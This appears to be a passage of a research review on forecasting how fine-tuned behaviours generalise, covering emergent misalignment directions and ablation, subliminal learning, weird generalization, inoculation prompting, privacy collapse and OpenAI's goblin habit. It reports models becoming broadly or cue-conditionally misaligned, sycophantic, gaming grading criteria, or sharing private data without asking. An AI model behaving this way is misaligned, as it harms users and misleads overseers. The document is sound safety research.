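If every harmful dataset pushed a model in the same direction, a developer could extract that direction once and check all new datasets against it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argued that different harmful datasets push a model in similar directions. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different sets of harmful advice and calculated a misalignment direction for each copy from the difference between the average activations for misaligned and aligned behaviour. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

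They also removed the direction from the activations, an intervention called ablation. If d is the direction with its length scaled to 1, ablation replaces each activation a with

a − (a · d) d

According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues did this at every layer and reduced misaligned answers in one copy from 17% to 0.25%. Using the same direction in two copies trained on other data removed 78% and 90% of their misalignment.

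Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats. They report these average cosine similarities:

| Original model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
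| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The two groups' results agree where their data overlap. Models trained on harmful advice have directions similar to one another and to that of a model trained on unpopular tastes in ordinary conversation. Their directions are not similar to those of models trained on insecure code or on tastes written as code. Soligo and colleagues' result therefore does not extend to all misaligned models, and a direction taken from bad medical advice may not help to check a dataset of code.

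Li and colleagues also tried ablation on the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This rise is surprising. Removing a direction with a cosine of −0.04 to the medical one leaves 99.9% of the medical direction's length, so it should have had almost no effect. With a cosine of 0.8, only 60% would remain, which helps explain why ablation transferred between Soligo and colleagues' models. The insecure-code direction must contain something else that kept the medical model aligned, or removing it must have damaged the model more generally. Li and colleagues don't report the effect of removing a random direction, which would help distinguish these explanations.

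A direction can also mix misalignment with style. If a model trained on code often gives its harmful answers as code and its harmless ones as prose, the difference between the averages will partly point towards code. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, acknowledge that their directions may include such differences. To find the parts of the model responsible for misalignment, they took three copies of a small Qwen model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, which would almost never happen by chance.

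Restoring the original model's output at each copy's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. This strengthens the case for a mechanism shared by the advice datasets, but the test used only nine prompts and no model trained on code, so it does not address Li and colleagues' objection.

Nadaf's experiments do include code, and they control for style. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answer after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious, so only the description of the speaker could change the activations. He summarised the changes in each of four domains, including code, as a set of four directions. On a scale where 1 means that two sets span the same space and random sets score about 0.0008, every pair of domains scored between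 0.48 and 0.55. The original model therefore seems to represent a reckless speaker in partly the same way for code as for advice. However, a contrast between formal and casual speakers scored even higher, at 0.80, so some of the overlap between domains may come from using similar system prompts in each.

Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the harmful advice it was being trained to give, so it may have lost the ability to act recklessly at all.

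These results don't show that training on insecure code moves a model along the shared directions. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on insecure code, only 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material. A stronger test would use a model that insecure code does misalign, such as Li and colleagues' Olmo, and measure how far the training moves it along directions extracted before training with Nadaf's method.

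## Cases in which similarity of the data misleads

Similarity to the training data misleads when a fine-tuned behaviour spreads to prompts that look different from that data, or fails to spread to prompts that look similar. Researchers have produced both results on purpose, and OpenAI found a related case by accident in ChatGPT. In most of these cases, people judged similarity by reading the text and did not report the distance between activations. Such a case is evidence against text similarity as a predictor. It is evidence against representational distance only if that distance must have stayed the same while the outcome changed, for instance because two experiments used the same model and prompts.

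### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps.

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats.
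2. Have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those answers.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

A student model trained only on numbers generated by a teacher that favours cats often favours cats too. Lists of numbers look very different from questions about animals, so similarity of text would not have predicted this.

Subliminal learning depends heavily on whether teacher and student come from the same original model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their random starting weights, pre-training data order, or both. They measured how much more likely a student was to name the animal its teacher favoured than was a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

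| Student compared with teacher | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared origin is therefore not strictly necessary, although earlier results had suggested it was, but it makes a large difference. Sharing weights does not make number lists look more like questions about animals to a reader. The distance between them inside the student could differ, but models that differ only in random seed probably place numbers and animals about equally far apart.

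The one-step formula suggests why shared weights matter. Suppose a model's output depends on two weights, and the teacher's weights differ from the original model's by (0, 2). A question about animals has activation (0, 1), so the teacher's output for it is 2 higher. Two number prompts have activations (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), so the teacher's outputs for them differ from the original's by only 0.4 and −0.4. A student that starts from the original weights must change them by (0, 2) to match both outputs, which gives it the teacher's entire preference. Yet the centroid of the number prompts is (1, 0), at a cosine distance of 1 from the animal question. In a student with different starting weights, the prompts have different activations, so matching the same outputs changes the weights in a different way.

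Distance from a centroid could therefore fail to predict the spread here, though nobody has reported that distance for a real model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* instead compared the activation changes that training caused in the student with those that steering caused in the teacher. That comparison requires a trained student.

Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched their frequencies, and 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, though only 5–36% did in a second model family. Measuring the distance between prompts could not detect this, because the prompts stayed the same.

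Similar traits also need not produce similar data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher told to like tigers and one told to like lions may write quite different numbers. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's trait can even strengthen a different trait in the student more than the same trait. The student may not acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that these tests can't distinguish a liking for owls from a tendency to mention them, because the usual teachers all like the thing in question.

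### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

Weird generalization is a similar effect in which a model fine-tuned on true or harmless answers generalizes from them in a strange way. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

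In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) strengthened the old-fashioned persona that a model can adopt after training on old bird names. They first trained Qwen3-8B only on 600 requests that began with the name Michael and had old bird names as answers. When they then asked it general questions with Michael's name in front, 8.1% of its answers showed the persona. When they added 20,000 training requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate for Michael reached 77.3%.

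The same pattern appeared in subliminal learning. After training on 5,000 number lists from a teacher told to speak German, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists were added, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

These results count against representational distance as a predictor. Both runs used the same original model, old-fashioned examples and test questions, so every distance between those examples and questions was also the same, yet the rate rose ninefold for the bird names. Distance from the centroid of the whole training set would change, but it could easily change in the wrong direction.

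Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model, which can be illustrated with specific numbers. Suppose a request for a bird from Michael has activation (3, 1), the same request from Alice has (3, 0), and another question from Michael has (0, 1). Raising the output for the first prompt by 1 changes the weights by (0.3, 0.1), which raises the output for the third by only 0.1. If the output for Alice's request must stay the same, the weights change by (0, 1) instead, and the output for the third prompt rises by 1. Adding as many of Alice's requests as Michael's to the training data therefore makes the spread ten times as large, even though it moves the data's centroid further from the third prompt, from a cosine distance of 0.68 to 0.84.

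Datasets with surprising effects are not rare. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 small datasets that each cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as a nineteenth-century persona. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers. In 63% of trials, the researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Unlike the effects of number sequences, the effects of 72% of the datasets appeared in all five other models tested. The cause therefore seems to lie mostly in the data, though some datasets lost their effect when the team repeated the training. The collection would be a good test of activation distances, which Ye and colleagues did not use to judge how surprising a dataset is.

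### Helpful assistants that reveal private information

Harmless-looking data can also damage a model's judgement about what to keep private. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful responses. In one version, the assistant asks before looking through emails or files, while in the other it uses whatever it can access. Neither version contains a privacy violation.

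Goel and colleagues fine-tuned six models on each of two versions of the training data, one with a more independent assistant and one with a cautious assistant. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios about sharing personal information. Training on the more independent assistant reduced accuracy by an average of 70.2% relative to the original model (a fall from 50% to 25% would count as 50%), and by 98.1% in GPT-4o-mini. Goel and colleagues report losses under 1.5% for the cautious version, but their chart shows losses of 14–17% in three of the six models. The gap between the versions is still very large, and no distance between prompts could have predicted it because both versions use the same prompts.

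Existing datasets had smaller effects. These are the relative changes in accuracy:

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about feelings | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| School maths problems | −1.7% | −4.4% |

Fine-tuning on the code did as much damage as fine-tuning on customer support data, although the code mentions no people and includes no personal information. Goel and colleagues suspect that training on code that prints internal variables taught the models to treat any available information as acceptable to share.

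They also examined activations in Llama 3 8B, using a direction that points from responses that leak information to responses that protect it. Fine-tuning reversed this direction in the last layer (the cosine between the directions before and after was −0.75), while a direction for common-sense reasoning hardly changed. This comparison needs the fine-tuned model, so it cannot serve as a forecast. They also projected individual training examples onto the privacy direction and found emotional, first-person conversations at the harmful end. These projections could become a forecast, but they only read the extreme examples and did not test whether the projections predict how much harm a dataset does.

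### One added instruction

Inoculation prompting limits the spread of an unwanted behaviour by asking for it during training. In the simplest test in *Inoculation Prompting*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish, written in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary chats. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it afterwards, the model almost never used Spanish in chats but often still used capitals. An instruction to use capitals instead reduced the use of capitals but not of Spanish.

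Both habits came from the same examples, so the distance from the training prompts to an ordinary chat is the same for both. The instruction may increase that distance, but this would predict less spread of both habits, not just one. Measuring distance between activations would have the same problem unless the measure included the answers.

The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. This fits the one-step formula. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 99%, the error on the training example falls from 0.99 to 0.01, so the answers to other prompts change much less.

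What the model already knows affects the result too. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After this lesson, but not before it, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. A similar lesson about Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect. The prompt's text stays the same, so text similarity can't explain the change. Activations might, but the researchers measured only answers and their probabilities.

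A fixed instruction may also work simply because it begins every training example. The model can then learn to show all its new behaviours only after that sentence, whatever the sentence means. Varying the wording should weaken this effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests this on a sports dataset. In the table, leakage measures how much of the unwanted trait remains, from 0 to 1, and retention measures how much of the wanted trait survives.

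| Training | Qwen: leakage | Qwen: retention | Gemma: leakage | Gemma: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.887 | 89.7% | 0.769 | 94.5% |
| Fixed instruction | 0.285 | 19.3% | 0.194 | 14.3% |
| Rephrased instructions | 0.645 | 71.7% | 0.220 | 23.2% |

In Qwen, varying the instruction's wording undid 60% of the reduction in leakage and restored most of the wanted trait, so much of the benefit seems to have come from using one fixed sentence. Varying the wording changed little in Gemma, perhaps because training linked both traits to the whole family of instructions.

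In *Inoculation Prompting*'s tests with insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most emergent misalignment. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. Most measures of text similarity should place the two instructions close together, even though their effects differed.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

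An inoculated model often still misbehaves when a prompt contains some reminder of its training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The fishing-trip question that set off their fish-recipe model is one example. These are some of their other results, as percentages of misaligned answers:

| Training | Cue in the test prompt | With cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Answer inside a Python string | 31.2 | below 2.1 |
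| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Answer inside a Python string | 0.41 | about a tenth of that |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Answer is for a class | 7.1 | near 0 |

The last row changes how to interpret one of Betley and colleagues' controls, which had seemed free of broad misalignment. In GPT-4.1, the misalignment was present but appeared only with the right cue. GPT-4o showed very little of it even with the cue (0.3%).

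These results broadly suggest that resemblance to the training data matters, but it is hard to predict which resemblances will matter. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that negating a training instruction often still brought out the behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between random seeds. These studies varied the wording and measured behaviour, so it is unknown whether such prompts produce similar activations.

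One comparison, by Dubiński and colleagues, does hold every prompt constant. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. Under that instruction, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, there was no misalignment under a harmless variant of the instruction or one asking for correct answers. In two other models, misalignment rose as the training answers became less probable to the model. Again, the size of the error seems to matter, and distances between prompts don't measure it.

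Mixing in harmless examples can also strengthen a cue's effect. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, varying the share that gamed a grading criterion under an instruction to do so. When all the examples did this, the trained model was about as misaligned under that instruction as the original model (6.7%). When only 20% did and the rest were ordinary answers, the rate rose to 15.7%.

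### The goblins in ChatGPT

In April 2026, OpenAI described a habit that had spread in ChatGPT, where use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was prompted to act as a playful mentor. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for answers with goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem.

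The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response under that personality as elsewhere, so the habit looks largely confined to that personality. But during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Judged by that growth, the habit seems to have spread almost completely.

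The same fine-tuned habit can be narrow by one measure and broad by another. Suppose training adds 2.3 to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin under every prompt. A rate of 1% then becomes about 9%, and a rate of 0.01% becomes about 0.1%. Both rates grow roughly tenfold, but the first rises by about 8 percentage points and the second by less than a tenth of a point. The habit therefore looks broad when measured by ratios and narrow when measured in percentage points. A distance could predict one measure well and the other badly.

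Some of the spread probably came more directly, from training data that mentioned goblins. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training data for later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. Once the word is in the ordinary training data, its use in ordinary answers no longer counts as a behaviour spreading beyond the context it was trained in.

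OpenAI published no distances between the Nerdy prompt and the others. Zhao and colleagues measured one for a nearly identical prompt, but in a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on purpose-made examples.

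## Other predictors: behaviour on the training domain and forecasts by language models

A developer can try to predict where a trained behaviour will appear without measuring representational distance. One way is to measure how often the model shows the behaviour on the training domain and estimate the rate elsewhere from that. The developer could also have a language model read the training data and forecast where the behaviour will spread, or run an experiment that needs fewer resources than fine-tuning and assume that fine-tuning would have similar effects. Distance is worth measuring only if it predicts better than these methods or is available sooner.

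### Accuracy on the line

Classifiers that do well on familiar data usually do well on unfamiliar data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on a different dataset. For many pairs of datasets, almost all the models fell on one line. For 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of it, R² was 0.995.

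The lines fit best after a probit transform of both accuracies. The probit of a share p, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so a small change in accuracy near 0% or 100% changes the probit more than the same change near 50%.

The error bounds of domain adaptation use distance to limit how far two accuracies can differ. Here the accuracies often differ a lot, yet one predicts the other almost exactly. Miller and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple case with two classes, whose inputs follow bell curves around opposite centres. In the new data, the distance between the centres is multiplied by α and the spread of each class by γ, and the centres also shift in a random direction. If the inputs have enough dimensions, any linear classifier trained on the old data then satisfies

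Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 98% falls to 92%. The random shift does not appear in the formula. It can move each class a long way with little effect on accuracy, so the distance moved is a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy in this example.

On some datasets, models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data don't fall along a line. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue images from familiar hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that the models most accurate on familiar data are the least accurate on unfamiliar data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on new data without labels, from how often models agree with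 each other, but it still needs several trained models.

### Persona rates on the line

Mukherjee and colleagues replaced accuracy with a persona's elicitation rate. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, and fitted

Φ⁻¹(rate in another domain) ≈ intercept + slope × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

As described earlier, the fit was close for unsafe advice, with an R² of at least 0.9 in all ten pairs of domains. It was also close for four pairs that concerned sycophancy.

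For OLMo-3-7B trained on unsafe medical advice, the slope for extreme-sports questions was 0.82. Suppose the intercept is −0.3 (invented for illustration) and the model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions. The probit of 84% is 0.99, so the predicted probit for sports questions is −0.3 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.51, or a rate of about 70%.

The fit is close partly because the models vary so widely. The team used learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some models had probably learned almost nothing and others had learned the persona thoroughly. A line fitted across such a wide range can have a high R² even if it is imprecise for models trained at ordinary settings.

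For models left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. But the median error was almost the same, at 9.9 and 10.1 percentage points, so R² was probably higher for sycophancy because its rates varied more, not because the predictions were closer. Slopes can also differ between models. From extreme sports to medicine, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while those of the other four models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

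Fitting each line requires several models already fine-tuned on the training domain and tested in both domains. Using the line to predict a new model's behaviour requires that model's rate in the training domain, which is available only after training, when the developer could test the model on the other domain directly. The lines are more useful for showing which training choices change the relationship between the two rates.

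### Training only some of the layers

The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning hardly changed the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, LoRA and changes to weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted it by at most 0.13. These methods reduced unsafe answers outside the training domain mainly by making the model learn the persona less well, as the theory of spillover would suggest.

Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and left the rest unchanged. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. The table applies OLMo's slopes from medicine to extreme sports, again with an invented intercept of −0.3 for all three lines.

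| Layers trained | Slope | Sports rate if medical rate is 16% | If 50% | If 84% | If 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 1.15 | 7% | 38% | 80% | 98% |
| All | 0.82 | 13% | 38% | 70% | 92% |
| Last three | 0.69 | 16% | 38% | 65% | 87% |

A lower slope reduces spread only when the model has learned the behaviour well. The real models show a similar pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues made 1,450 comparisons between models whose rates of the behaviour in the training domain were within two points of each other. Training the last layers instead of the first reduced the rate in other domains by a median of 2 points. When both models showed the behaviour in at least half their responses on the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

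Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers were trained, with similar rates in the training domain and elsewhere. Distance in the original model cannot predict these results by itself, because it does not depend on which layers are trained. The tangent kernel does, so it might predict the lower slopes for unsafe advice, but it would also have to predict the different result for sycophancy.

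### Forecasts from reading the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can read a dataset and predict harm before a model is fine-tuned on it. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common.

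To find the answers, they tested the models before and after fine-tuning with 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure. Each question has one misaligned option. The benchmark counts a failure as increased if the model chose that option significantly more often after training, and by a larger margin than harmless training data would normally cause.

The test set has 426 questions, all about the five strongest models and about datasets held out from the forecasters' training. The failure increased in 22% of cases. The main score is AUROC, which here is the chance that a forecast rates a randomly chosen case with an increase above a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

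| Forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's own rate of misaligned choices before training | 0.41 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.45 |
| Frontier models shown 100 training examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open-weight model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| How often the failure increased in earlier runs | 0.71 |
| Frontier models also shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
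| The decomposed forecaster | 0.80 |

All 17 frontier models made forecasts from reading examples, and all did worse than a forecast that ignores the dataset and uses only how common each failure is. The decomposed forecaster combines both kinds of information.

1. A language model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns.
2. Another model uses the report to score how coherently the data push towards each failure.
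3. A logistic regression, fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, turns four numbers into a probability:

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96F − 0.50C + 2.40B − 0.19M

F is how often the failure increased in earlier runs, C is the dataset's score for this failure, B is its highest score for any failure, and M is the model's rate of misaligned choices before training. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the probability is 12%. C and B nearly always rise together, and the probability is 48% for a dataset one standard deviation above average on both, compared with 2% for a dataset one standard deviation below.

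Reading the data mainly helps the forecaster identify dangerous datasets. Among questions about the same failure, reading the data raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. Among questions about the same dataset, the forecaster reached 0.84 with F and M alone, and reading the data did not improve this. The same few failures tend to increase regardless of what the harmful data contain, much as some prompts may draw harmful answers from any misaligned model.

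Distance between prompts can suggest where a failure will appear, but it cannot distinguish insecure code from secure code written for the same requests, which a reader of the data could do easily. The forecaster predicts only whether a failure will become more common in general, not which prompts it will appear on. A developer could therefore use the forecaster to decide whether a dataset is dangerous and distance to decide where to test the resulting model.

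The multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for what a model writes in conversation. Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from an ordinary chat dataset, and models trained on the rest chose fewer misaligned options. But in long conversations with GPT-4.1, they found no clear improvement over using the unfiltered dataset. Among the increases that the benchmark counts, about 15% of those caused by datasets other than the harmless controls were also smaller than one percentage point.

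### Cheaper experiments in place of fine-tuning

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of predictors on the same fine-tuned models. They trained three models on 24 traits, one at a time, using 50 example answers for each, and measured how much the other traits changed. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The table gives each predictor's Spearman correlation with these changes. The last column converts the correlation into the chance that the predictor puts two random changes in the right order, assuming that both the predictor and the changes follow a bell curve.

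| Predictor | Correlation | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same data | 0.71 | 76% |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 | 74% |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average change after training the same model on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 | 64% |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | 62% |
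| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 | 62% |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
| Eight examples in the prompt, instruction-tuned model | 0.16 | 55% |

The fourth row predicts nearly the same changes whatever trait the model learns, so it is a fixed ranking. It did as well as the system prompt and much better than Claude. Hunter and colleagues call this general change "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B, drift mostly made the model more like its base version, before instruction tuning. Across the 24 traits, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two versions, though this result comes from a single model. When both versions are public, a developer can measure that difference without fine-tuning.

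Asking for the trait in a system prompt also takes little compute and can be done before training, but the developer has to know which trait the data will produce. That was easy here because the researchers wrote each dataset to show a particular trait. It would be difficult for lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats.

The two results for examples in the prompt show that this method can work well on one model and fail on a closely related one. Its success also depends on how the examples are presented. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful examples led to broad misalignment when the prompt framed them as behaviour to continue, but that harmful content alone was not enough.

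### Models that forecast their own behaviour

So far there is little sign that a model has an advantage over outsiders in predicting its own future behaviour. In Hunter and colleagues' tests, the models predicted the direction of their own changes correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude, which had never seen the models' results. Self-forecasts did worse than chance on AlignmentForecastBench, but the models making them were weaker than the frontier models in the comparison and may just be worse at forecasting.

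Training can improve such forecasts. A developer could fine-tune copies of a model on many datasets, record how each copy answers questions from other domains, and then train the original model to give those answers when its prompt contains examples from the relevant dataset. With enough of this training, the model might predict the effects of a new dataset without being fine-tuned on it. Small-scale trials have had some success, but mainly in predicting kinds of spread that a person could also have guessed.

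*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. This complication does not arise when one model forecasts another. A self-predicting model can therefore score well against its old behaviour while being wrong about its current behaviour, so the fair test is to measure the behaviour again after training. On one benchmark, the trained models' descriptions of themselves became more accurate, but so did a forecast that used only the average behaviour of other models, because training had made the models more typical.

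### Comparison with distance

The results below use different measures and come from different tasks, so the last column does not rank the methods.

| Predictor | What it needs | When available | What it predicts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between prompts | The original model's activations | Before training | Which groups of prompts draw the most harm | Average correlation of −0.73 across bins of 20 prompts (Li and colleagues) |
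| Rate in the training domain | Other models fine-tuned on that domain, and the new model's rate | After training | The rate in another domain | Median R² of 0.94 on new models for sycophancy, 0.67 for unsafe advice |
| Decomposed forecaster | The dataset and records of earlier runs | Before training | Whether a failure becomes more common | AUROC of 0.80 |
| Prompted language model | A sample of the data or a description of the trait | Before training | Whether a failure becomes more common, or how other traits change | AUROC of 0.65; correlation of 0.35 |
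| Same training on other models | The dataset and other models to fine-tune | Before training the new model | How other traits change | Correlation of 0.71 |
| Drift | Earlier runs of the same model on other data | Before training | How traits change after almost any training | Correlation of 0.58 |
| System prompt | The original model and the name of the trait | Before training | How other traits change | Correlation of 0.58 |
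| Examples in the prompt | The original model and a few examples | Before training | How other traits change | Correlation of 0.67 in a base model, 0.16 in its instruction-tuned version |
| Self-forecast | The original model | Before training | How its own traits change | Correlation of 0.24 |

Distance is the only method here that ranks individual prompts before training, and it needs no earlier fine-tuning runs. But if the estimate for single prompts is right, distance orders two prompts correctly only about 57% of the time.

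No study appears to have tested distance between prompts against these other predictors on the same fine-tuned models. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues examined activations, but only after fine-tuning. Chen, Lee and colleagues did not test Wang and colleagues' method of adding average activations, because it needs a model's activations, which closed models such as GPT-4.1 do not provide. The nearest comparison is a study of skills by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who found that plain activations predicted almost nothing, while their score based on interpretable features did well.

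Hunter and colleagues' experiment would suit the missing test, since they published their data and the models have open weights. A distance would have to include the answers as well as the prompts, and its correlation would have to exceed the 0.58 that drift achieves. The effect of training one trait on a second was only weakly correlated (0.18) with the effect of training the second on the first. A symmetric distance could therefore reach a correlation of at most about 0.77, by the calculation used earlier for Liu and colleagues' values.
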